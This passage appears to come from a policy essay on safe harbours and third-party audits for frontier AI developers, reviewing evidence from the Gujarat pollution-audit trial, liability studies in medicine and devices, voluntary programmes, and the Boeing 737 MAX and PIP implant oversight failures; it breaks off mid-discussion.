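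The readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particles from factory boilers, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories met it, and they put 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. This cluster could have an innocent explanation. Factories might clean up only until they comply, as they would if the limit acted as a ceiling on effort, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet.

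To find out, the economists sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in the narrow band, and 59% were above the limit. The auditors had been making numbers up, apparently even for some very clean factories, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. So the limit in Gujarat was barely a floor on effort, and it was not a ceiling either, because few factories had kept their pollution just below it.

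### What the reform changed

The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this might happen but not when. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

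The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the reformed group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The clustering in particle readings shrank but did not disappear:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

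The reform changed how the same auditors reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reform. This is encouraging for AI oversight, because a government might get better audits from the auditors it already has.

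About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution across the whole sample, including factories that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings are genuine.

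The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. It barely changed because the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made nearly all of the pollution cuts. When the regulator found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Factories responded to the level at which severe punishment became likely, which was far above the legal limit.

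An honest audit therefore changes behaviour only if failing it has bad consequences. A safe harbour would create a penalty, because a developer that failed would lose its protection. The signed version of SB 813 penalises developers very little, since they can decline an audit. Even in Gujarat, where a factory that filed no audit risked closure, about 30% of the factories in the trial filed none in a typical year, and the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely to stay out of the ordinary audit system.

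Among the cleaner three quarters of factories, the estimated effect on pollution was close to zero, so there is no sign that they reduced their efforts once they could count on an accurate audit to pass them. But passing gave them no legal protection, so the trial cannot show whether a certificate that does would become a ceiling on effort.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits from lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what factories spent on reducing pollution counts only equipment.

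### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show which part of the reform caused its effects, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately and get meaningful estimates. The researchers also thought that some parts would fail alone. A higher fee without checks would let an auditor keep the difference or share it with the factory. Checks alone would leave factories free to hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Random assignment alone would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the measurements.

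Two comparisons suggest that linking pay to accuracy and the fear of detection each had an effect. In the reformed group, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. There was no similar jump in the comparison group. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary factories after engineers had unexpectedly re-measured one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so other things may have contributed.

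This is a problem for legislators, who may want to adopt only one or two parts of a package. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in the signed SB 813, removes the crudest way of buying a good report. But the developer can still choose a lenient auditor, and the ban does not require anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. The Gujarat trial gives no reason to expect that ban alone to cut false reports by 80%.

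Gujarat's regulator adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial, the regulator approved random allocation, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, also credits the trial with prompting the change. The trial lasted only two years, and the economists warn that the effects might fade if those doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

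### More inspections

The same economists ran a second trial in Gujarat at the same time, on the government's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the regulator's inspection rate for one group of factories and required it to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

They suspect that the random visits went to the wrong places. Using an economic model fitted to the data, they estimate that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. This estimate depends on the model, so it is less certain than the small effect of the extra visits, which was measured in the experiment. But it fits with how the regulator punished factories. A random visit will often find a factory moderately over the limit, which this regulator mostly let off lightly, while an experienced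 official can guess which factories are far over it.

Requiring every AI developer to have an audit once or twice a year is more like the random visits than the chosen ones. There are so few frontier developers that it is easy to decide which to visit, but it is harder to decide what to examine inside each company, such as a new model's ability to help with weapons or the way staff use an unreleased model. An auditor that spreads its time evenly over everything a law lists may learn little. In Gujarat, the public regulator knew where to look, and a government that leaves all the checking to private overseers may never learn this.

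Random inspections worked better in California's workplaces. Safety inspectors usually visit after complaints or violations, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with, and a simple comparison would make inspections look useless or harmful. But California's workplace safety agency has chosen some inspections at random since the 1990s, as Scientific American's *Job Killer?* describes. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) therefore compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

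Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or the companies' chances of survival.

These employers were already paying for injuries through workers' compensation, an insurance system that pays injured employees whether or not the employer was at fault and in return generally bars them from suing for negligence. If that cost had given employers enough incentive, an inspector should have found little to improve. Perhaps premiums responded too weakly to each company's own record, or managers had overlooked cheap precautions that an outsider noticed. Either way, the result supports adding an enforced floor to a system in which companies already pay for harm. We can't tell from injury counts whether any employer did more than the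 safety rules required.

### When a minimum puts people off

In the simple model of a developer's spending, a floor could not make a single developer do less safety work, because the developer cared only about its costs. But people may also do safety work out of goodwill, and a rule that treats them as potential shirkers could reduce that goodwill.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this idea with pairs of students, one acting as a worker and the other as an employer. The worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each one. Giving points represented effort at work. The employer could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Workers stated what they would give in each case before they learned what the employer had decided. A selfish worker would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum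 when controlled, so an employer who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

Many workers were not selfish, and on average they gave less when the employer controlled them:

| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The averages combine two opposite reactions. Suppose one worker would freely give 40 points and another nothing. A minimum of 10 makes the second worker give 10, but if the first feels distrusted and cuts back to 20, the average falls from 20 to 15. A low minimum makes selfish workers give only slightly more and can still offend generous ones, which is probably why the minimum of 5 reduced the average most. A minimum of 20 made selfish workers give enough to offset most of the loss from generous workers cutting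 back.

This is the main experimental evidence that a floor can discourage extra effort, and it has not replicated well. *Hidden Costs of Control: Three Repetitions and an Extension* reports three attempts to repeat the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, using 364 subjects. The results "largely conflict" with the original. Control still had a hidden cost, but it was mostly small, so employers had little reason not to set a minimum. The new subjects also answered the original questionnaire about their motivation in imaginary jobs, and their answers did not conflict with the earlier findings in the same way. People may report more resentment of control than they show in choices involving real money.

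A law also differs from the employer's decision in the experiment in that it applies to every company above some size, so no single developer has much reason to take it as a personal insult. If the effect carries over, it is mainly an argument against weak floors. SB 53 may be one, because it sets no required level of safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model of supply chains, a weak floor can also lower safety where a stricter one would not, though for an unrelated reason.

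Nobody in this game was liable for anything, so all effort above the minimum came from goodwill. Experiments on liability rules add the threat of having to pay. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues had subjects play companies that could invest in preventing accidents that would hurt others. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both produced more prevention than no liability. But subjects who faced no liability invested much more than the theory predicted, and liability made less difference than predicted.

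If AI companies behaved like these subjects, the standard model would overestimate how much a safe harbour reduces their effort. That is a big assumption, because a laboratory subject playing a company has no investors to answer to and no rival about to release a better model.

### From factories and students to AI companies

The Gujarat result most likely to hold for AI is that auditors tell paying clients what they want to hear, and that the same auditors report more honestly when their income stops depending on the client. Neither pattern is specific to textile factories. It is much less certain how much a similar reform would improve AI audits, because the Gujarat reform relied on being able to check an auditor's readings easily. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument. A second evaluator could repeat an AI auditor's tests on the same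 version of a model, which would expose work the auditor had skipped or invented, but not a danger that neither of them knew how to test for.

Random assignment could work even with only three auditors, because a lenient one would get no more clients than a strict one. But the three would keep meeting the same developers, and might hope for other work from them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn, as in financial accounting. This surely applies to frontier developers. They also think auditors with few competitors may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they conclude from recent American history that this is not enough without a regulator watching.

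Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish, and had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the year before the trial. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million are small for the companies that would pay them. Injured people using a damning audit in court may be a more serious threat. A safe harbour would strengthen that threat if it ended as soon as the auditor found a serious problem, but weaken it if it lasted until a slow decertification process had finished.

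Randomly assigning different rules to a handful of AI companies would reveal little, because even 473 factories were too few to separate the effects of the four parts of one reform. But each developer runs many safety tests on every new model. A government could pick some of those tests at random, pay an outside evaluator to repeat them, and find out within months how often the evaluator gets the same results.

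## Natural experiments with legal protection

Unlike the factories in Gujarat and the students in the laboratory, some hospitals, doctors and manufacturers have had legal protection for meeting a standard. Economists usually measure the protection's effect by comparing how much these groups changed with how much similar groups without it changed. If a practice spreads by 14 percentage points in states with a new law and by 4 points elsewhere, the law probably explains the 10-point difference, provided nothing else changed in only one group of states.

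### Encrypted data at hospitals

When a company loses personal data, most American states make it notify the people affected, which is expensive and embarrassing. By 2008 many states had excused companies whose lost data were encrypted (scrambled so that only someone with a key can read them). Texas and Florida were among the states that excused the company even if a thief also had the key. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used these blanket exceptions to study 4,325 hospitals between 2005 and 2008. The exceptions were a narrow safe harbour, because they removed the duty to notify people but did not change other liability.

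In states that passed a blanket exception, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states whose notification laws had no such exception, it rose from 50% to 54%. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Miller and Tucker estimate that an exception raised adoption by about 11 percentage points.

Some of that could be catching up, since hospitals in the exception states started further behind. Miller and Tucker also looked at states whose notification laws did not cover hospitals, where an exception should have made no difference. Adoption there rose by about the same amount with an exception (47% to 54%) as without one (50% to 58%). This is good evidence that the exceptions had an effect, though the hospitals in these states had less catching up to do.

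The extra encryption did not reduce the number of data losses that became public. About 1.9% of hospitals had such a loss in a given year, and hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it. When Miller and Tucker used the exceptions to isolate encryption adopted because of the law, they estimated an increase of 1.5 points. The extra losses came mainly from missing equipment and fraud by employees, neither of which encryption does much to prevent. For example, a thief took a laptop holding the records of 28,400 patients, along with the username and password that a nurse at a Detroit-area hospital had kept with it.

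Miller and Tucker speculate that staff may look after a laptop less carefully if they think its data are safe, and that hospitals may pay less attention to which employees can open which records. They also speculate that a hospital that encrypts its data for a legal reward may do so less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its patients.

The study's main weakness is that it counts publicised losses rather than harm. Volunteers compiled the list from news reports and public records, and it treats a lost laptop that nobody can read the same as one that exposes thousands of people. Encryption may therefore have made the average loss much less damaging without changing the count. The exceptions may also have affected which losses became public, because a hospital that did not have to notify anyone could keep quiet. But that would have made encryption look better than it was, and the result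 hardly changed when Miller and Tucker left out losses known only from official databases.

The finding that losses did not fall is more believable than the finding that they rose. An increase of 1.5 points would mean that encryption more than doubled a typical hospital's risk, which seems far too much for a few careless employees to explain.

### How protection steers effort

Hospitals can protect data in many ways, and the exceptions rewarded one of them, encryption. Suppose a hospital chooses whatever costs it least. It has a 10% chance each year of losing patient data, and notifying the patients would cost it $1 million. For $15,000 a year it can buy access controls, which limit the records each employee can open and halve the chance of a loss. For the same price it can buy encryption, which does not prevent losses but makes the data unreadable in 40% of them.

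| Rule | What the hospital buys | Its expected cost | Chance of losing readable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Access controls | $65,000 | 5% |
| Exception for all encrypted data | Encryption | $15,000 | 6% |
| Exception only if the data are unreadable | Both | $60,000 | 3% |

Under the blanket exception, the hospital stops paying for access controls because a loss no longer costs it anything. It still spends $15,000 on security, so an inspector who looked only at its budget would see no change. Patients are slightly worse off than without an exception. The narrower exception does best because the hospital gains from encryption only when encryption works, and it still has a reason to prevent the other losses.

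New York and Massachusetts were among the states with the narrower exception, which did not apply if someone had also obtained the encryption key. Miller and Tucker's comparison group combined these states with states that had no exception, so their results cannot show whether the narrower rule worked better. Encryption spread slowly in that group, which may mean that fewer hospitals adopt encryption when the exception is narrower.

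A certificate that listed particular tests could likewise lead an AI developer to move staff from open-ended research to passing those tests, even if the developer's total safety spending rose.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Removing liability might also reduce effort that helps nobody. Doctors who fear lawsuits are often said to practise "defensive medicine", ordering tests and treatments that protect them in court more than they help the patient. This practice is hard to measure because nearly every American patient can sue.

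The US military health system is an exception. During the period studied, active-duty soldiers could not sue military doctors or the government over negligent care at a base hospital. Their spouses could sue over care in the same hospital, and the soldiers themselves could sue over care in a civilian one. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when they are immune from lawsuits.

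Military hospitals may treat everyone differently from civilian hospitals, so Frakes and Gruber compared the gap between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients with the same gap for patients who could sue in both places. In one check limited to conditions that patients can't easily put off treating, patients who could always sue received about 3% less intensive care on base than off it. The gap was about 3 percentage points wider for active-duty patients, and that extra gap is the estimated effect of immunity.

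Patients might still end up on base for reasons that affect their treatment. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of 15 base hospitals between 2003 and 2013, which forced many soldiers into civilian care. After a closure, care for active-duty patients became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to care for other patients nearby.

Overall, Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity reduced hospital inpatient spending by 5%. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that diagnostic testing fell by 22%. The size of the overall effect is less certain than its direction. When Frakes and Gruber added children and older patients, their estimates ranged from about 4% to 13%.

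Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients. The outcomes they studied included deaths, unplanned returns to hospital and safety incidents such as avoidable complications. But only about 0.5% of patients died within 90 days of admission, so even a 10% increase in deaths, or roughly one more per 2,000 admissions, could be hard to detect. They call their evidence suggestive.

MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* (2020) reports that doctors who were immune from malpractice suits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. So the threat of a lawsuit seems to have made doctors do more tests but slightly fewer caesareans. Both make sense for a doctor who wants to avoid being sued, since a missed diagnosis and a botched operation can each lead to a claim.

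This is the best evidence in this literature for the supporters' side. It fits Calfee and Craswell's argument that people facing an unclear legal standard may take more care than is worthwhile. AI developers could similarly waste effort by running tests mainly to have something to show a jury.

However, doctors have an unusually strong incentive to order useless tests, because someone else usually pays for them. The military paid for the tests in this study, and insurers pay for most tests in civilian hospitals. An AI developer pays for its own tests, so it has less reason to run useless ones. Doctors also meet the patients their mistakes would harm, and military doctors still answered to their superiors, so they had reasons to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits.

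The NBER summary adds that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, which may affect how they respond to liability, and that soldiers are healthier than most patients. The estimate may also be too low, because a doctor who treats soldiers and their families on the same ward may not change habits between patients. Ending liability for everyone could therefore reduce care by more than 5%.

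### Safe harbours for following guidelines

Some reformers would rather protect only doctors who follow approved clinical guidelines. The first SB 813 offered AI developers similar protection, based on a certificate instead of a guideline. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed old malpractice claims in Oregon to estimate how each would have ended under such a rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, the claims dated from 2002 to 2009, and the rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in about 1% of them.

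Such a rule can help a doctor only if a guideline covered the treatment, the doctor followed it, and the patient would otherwise have won. Few claims meet all three conditions. On these numbers, a guideline safe harbour would leave almost all of the pressure from malpractice law in place, and very few patients would lose compensation.

Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might be safer care, because the rule could encourage more doctors to follow guidelines. But the doctors in these claims had never had a safe harbour, so their records cannot show how they would have responded to one. Also, if the protection would have helped in only one claim in a hundred, a well-informed doctor has little reason to change anything to get it. Doctors may overestimate their legal risk, though, so even weak protection could influence them.

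The Oregon result would not apply to the certificate in the first version of SB 813, because the certificate would have changed the outcome of far more claims.

### Medical devices after Riegel v. Medtronic

American law on medical devices comes closer to that kind of certificate. Under a 1976 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Companies selling Class III devices, the riskiest, must normally submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective to get premarket approval. But some high-risk devices can take an easier route, known as 510(k), if they are substantially equivalent to a device sold before the statute. The statute also bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

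For decades it was unclear whether that bar covered injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did for devices with premarket approval. Their makers became immune from many claims under state law, while the makers of devices that had taken the easier route did not. Members of Congress introduced three bills to reverse the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, but none succeeded.

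*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals rose more in the high-risk categories. This is what we would expect if companies cared about immunity, because it is worth more to a company whose product is more likely to injure someone.

Critics and supporters of safe harbours could both cite this result. Companies may have released dangerous products they would otherwise have held back. But they may also have put products through the FDA's most demanding review to get the immunity, which is how a safe harbour is supposed to work. A count of approvals cannot show which of these happened, or whether companies made each device less carefully. Other changes around 2008 could also have affected high-risk devices more than low-risk ones.

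Doctors also changed how they used devices. Gentry and McMichael think this is because patients who could no longer sue a manufacturer had more reason to sue the doctor. In AI, the doctor's equivalent would be a hospital or bank that uses a protected developer's model. The May 2025 version of SB 813, which gave its presumption only to developers, could have shifted lawsuits towards their customers in the same way.

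Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* comes closer to measuring safety. Using data on lawsuits against leading device companies, it finds that litigation appears to make companies develop safer devices. Litigation also reduces the number of new products, both from the companies sued and from others selling the same kind of device, but it does not seem to slow their patenting or affect other kinds of device. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, on the same research, says that lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell after *Riegel*, and that this decline prevented the loss of new products that litigation would have caused.

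If lawsuits make devices safer and *Riegel* reduced lawsuits, the ruling may have made some devices less safe than they would otherwise have been. This conclusion combines two findings, so it is weaker than one based on a direct count of injuries before and after the ruling. The same research also offers some support for immunity, since patients lose out when a useful device never reaches the market. Companies may also be sued because their devices are already causing trouble, which would give them a reason to withdraw products and improve them even without a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo try to address this problem by using *Riegel* and changes in the public reporting of injuries, both of which affected litigation but came from outside the company.

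### Less regulation and more liability

The FDA has also moved types of device into lower-risk classes, which lightens regulation and leaves companies more exposed to lawsuits. The economist Parker Rogers studied these moves in a Cato Institute research brief (2023). After device types moved from Class III to Class II, more companies entered the market, the price of procedures using those devices fell by 40%, and reports of some kinds of injury and malfunction became more common. After moves from Class II to Class I, the least regulated class, these reports became significantly less common.

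Rogers concludes that deregulation can make products safer by exposing companies to more litigation. The difference between the two moves roughly fits Shavell's model, in which liability is a poorer substitute for regulation where the harm is severe. The main doubt is that the FDA chose which types to reclassify. It presumably picked ones it already thought were safe, and some may have been getting safer anyway.

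Before 1976, liability was the main protection against the most dangerous medical devices, and it worked badly. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections, sterility and deaths. More than 200,000 women filed claims, and the company went bankrupt. Most victims received between about $750 and $2,000, so the company paid for only a small part of the harm.

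Thomason and colleagues want Congress to adopt the device model for AI in health care, with one federal standard, FDA oversight and a bar on different state rules. Their history makes a good case for review before sale but a weaker one for immunity, since the 1976 statute did not mention injury suits and the Supreme Court took another 32 years to settle the question. The FDA can also block the sale of a high-risk device until it has seen clinical evidence. No regulator or private overseer has comparable power over frontier AI models, or a comparably reliable way to test them.

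### Vaccines

In 1988 the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program sharply reduced vaccine manufacturers' liability, but strict regulation stayed in place. Injured people began to claim from a federal fund instead. Philipson, Sun and Goldman find that vaccine prices fell and vaccine safety did not change.

Their explanation is that the FDA already required so much of manufacturers that the threat of lawsuits only added cost. In Shavell's example, liability also became redundant once the mandatory standard was high enough, and in the economic model, the effect of protection on effort depended on the level of the standard. However, a single change in one small industry is weak evidence, because anything else that affected vaccine safety after 1988 could have hidden an effect. Safety might also have stayed the same because manufacturers feared for their reputations, or because the compensation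 fund gave officials a record of injuries to monitor.

Most AI safe harbour proposals, like Ball's, include neither a public agency that decides whether the product is safe enough to sell nor a fund for injured people.

### State cybersecurity laws

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 looks more like the AI proposals than any of the medical rules do. Like Utah's later law, it gives an affirmative defence to companies that follow a written security programme. The defence covers tort suits claiming that poor security led to a data breach. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to catch up. This rule sensibly addresses the worry that a safe harbour freezes safety practice, and drafters of AI bills could copy it. Several other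 states have since passed similar laws.

No one has published a good estimate of these laws' effect on companies' security, and one would be difficult to produce. Companies hide many attacks, as insurers discovered when they struggled to price cyber policies. A national company faces lawsuits in many states, so a defence in one state may have little influence on how it spends its security budget. The states that passed these laws may also differ from the others in ways that affect security, and attackers' methods changed a great deal over the same years.

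A good study would track the number and cost of successful attacks at similar companies in states with and without a law, using a source that does not depend on the companies' own notices. Counting the companies that adopted a recognised framework would not be enough, because the encryption exceptions looked successful by that kind of measure.

Ohio's law probably steers effort less than the encryption exceptions did, because a recognised framework covers access controls and staff training as well as encryption. How well the law works will depend on how closely courts check that a company followed its programme.

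### Voluntary programmes

Supporters of certification often hope that companies will take a voluntary scheme seriously because they value their reputation. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has been a long test of this. The American industry's trade association started it after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with their neighbours. In the early years, nobody from outside checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

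King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for plant size and the kind of chemicals they made. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. They found no sign that the programme sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the comparison cannot prove that the programme slowed their emissions cuts. Members may have joined because they expected difficulty cutting emissions. But membership clearly wasn't a sign that a company was cutting emissions quickly, and customers or regulators would have been wrong to treat it as one. Because the programme also offered no legal protection, its failure is evidence against unchecked promises, not against safe harbours. An AI safe harbour without an outside auditor,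 like the one in Illinois's SB 3444, would have rewarded much the same kind of promise.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and some of the plants had committed to doing so. This policy is a mild safe harbour because it protects a company from its regulator but not from the people it harms.

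Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. One explanation is that a company that promises to improve to avoid a penalty mainly needs to look as if it is improving. Miller and Tucker suspected something similar of hospitals that adopted encryption for a legal reward.

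Regulators decide which plants to inspect and whom to threaten, so the plants in each group probably differed in other ways. Recorded violations also depend on how often an inspector visits. Even so, the results suggest that a government should keep its own inspectors after it gives companies credit for checking themselves. The results also raise a problem for a voluntary safe harbour, which will most attract the developers that most fear being sued. If those developers have the worst records, they may be the least likely to keep their promises.

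### Effects on effort compared

None of these studies directly shows a company cutting back on useful safety work because it gained protection from lawsuits, though the device research comes closest. The studies also deal with fairly common harms, such as lost laptops and failed implants. Nuclear power, where the law caps operators' liability, is a closer parallel to frontier AI for rare disasters.

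| Legal change or programme | What happened to effort | What happened to safety | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to notify people about lost encrypted data | Probably redirected: hospitals bought more encryption | Publicised losses did not fall | Counts losses, not harm |
| Immunity for military doctors treating soldiers | Waste trimmed: 5% less spending on inpatients | No measurable harm | Healthy patients, salaried doctors and few deaths |
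| Hypothetical safe harbour for following guidelines in Oregon | Unknown | Unknown; about 1% of claims would have ended differently | No doctor had the protection |
| Immunity for devices with premarket approval | Possibly lowered; approvals of high-risk products rose | Fewer lawsuits, which appear to make devices safer | No direct estimate of the effect on injuries |
| Reduced liability for vaccine makers | No visible effect | No visible effect; prices fell | One industry, under strict FDA rules |
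| Ohio's and other states' cybersecurity defences | Unknown | Unknown | No good estimate |
| Responsible Care (no legal protection) | No visible increase | Members cut emissions more slowly than non-members | Dirtier companies chose to join |
| Lower penalties for plants that report their own violations | Depended on inspections and past record | Better where plants kept their commitments | Regulators chose whom to inspect |

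## Histories of delegated safety oversight

Most of the companies, hospitals and doctors in the natural experiments had legal protection without a private overseer to decide who deserved it. Aircraft makers, medical device companies, bond issuers and nuclear power plants have worked under private oversight for decades, and governments have relied on the results. That oversight failed badly in the first three industries but seems to have worked in nuclear power, even though the law caps plant owners' liability for an accident.

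### Boeing's own certifiers

Every new American airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has delegated part of the checking to manufacturers for more than 50 years. When Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, some of its engineers acted as the FAA's "authorised representatives". They remained on Boeing's payroll while deciding, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of the design met its rules. A programme created in 2005 gave the FAA less say over who was appointed. These engineers were supposed to handle well-understood, low-risk designs and leave anything new or critical to the FAA.

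The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as approval came closer. Boeing had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle at which air met the plane. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people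 on board.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

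One of the representatives asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues dismissed those concerns, which never reached the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

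Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

FAA approval did not protect Boeing from lawsuits. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that approval of an aircraft design does not by itself block injury claims under state law. Boeing therefore had to meet a regulatory floor while remaining exposed to liability, and it still skimped on safety. The 737 MAX crashes and the 20-month grounding cost it around $20 billion. For the Southwest contract alone, avoiding simulator training made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 2 percentage points.

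Boeing's managers probably thought the risk was much smaller than that. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The economic models assume that a company knows how dangerous its product is, but Boeing's engineers knew things that its decision-makers did not. Liability cannot make managers more careful about a risk they do not know about.

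The FAA made its own mistakes. Its managers had overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing on other safety questions, including the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on another airliner. Taking the delegated work back from Boeing would therefore have helped only if the FAA's managers had listened to their experts.

In *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020), the House committee presented a reform bill based on its findings, and Congress passed a revised version that December. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and penalises managers who interfere with the work of company engineers acting for the agency. It also gives the FAA a say in choosing these engineers, though Boeing still pays its own.

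### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

An outside certifier does not answer to managers at the company it checks, but it can still miss a great deal. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for more than seven years under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm.

Under European law, private companies called notified bodies certified medical devices. Governments designated these companies, and each manufacturer chose and paid one. TÜV, a notified body, approved the quality system of the implant maker PIP in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that TÜV checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. PIP sold almost a million implants, and more than 18,000 French women had theirs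 removed.

TÜV told PIP in advance when its inspectors were coming, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. The French health products agency discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a court eventually convicted its managers of fraud.

TÜV could have found a clue in PIP's purchasing records. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November.

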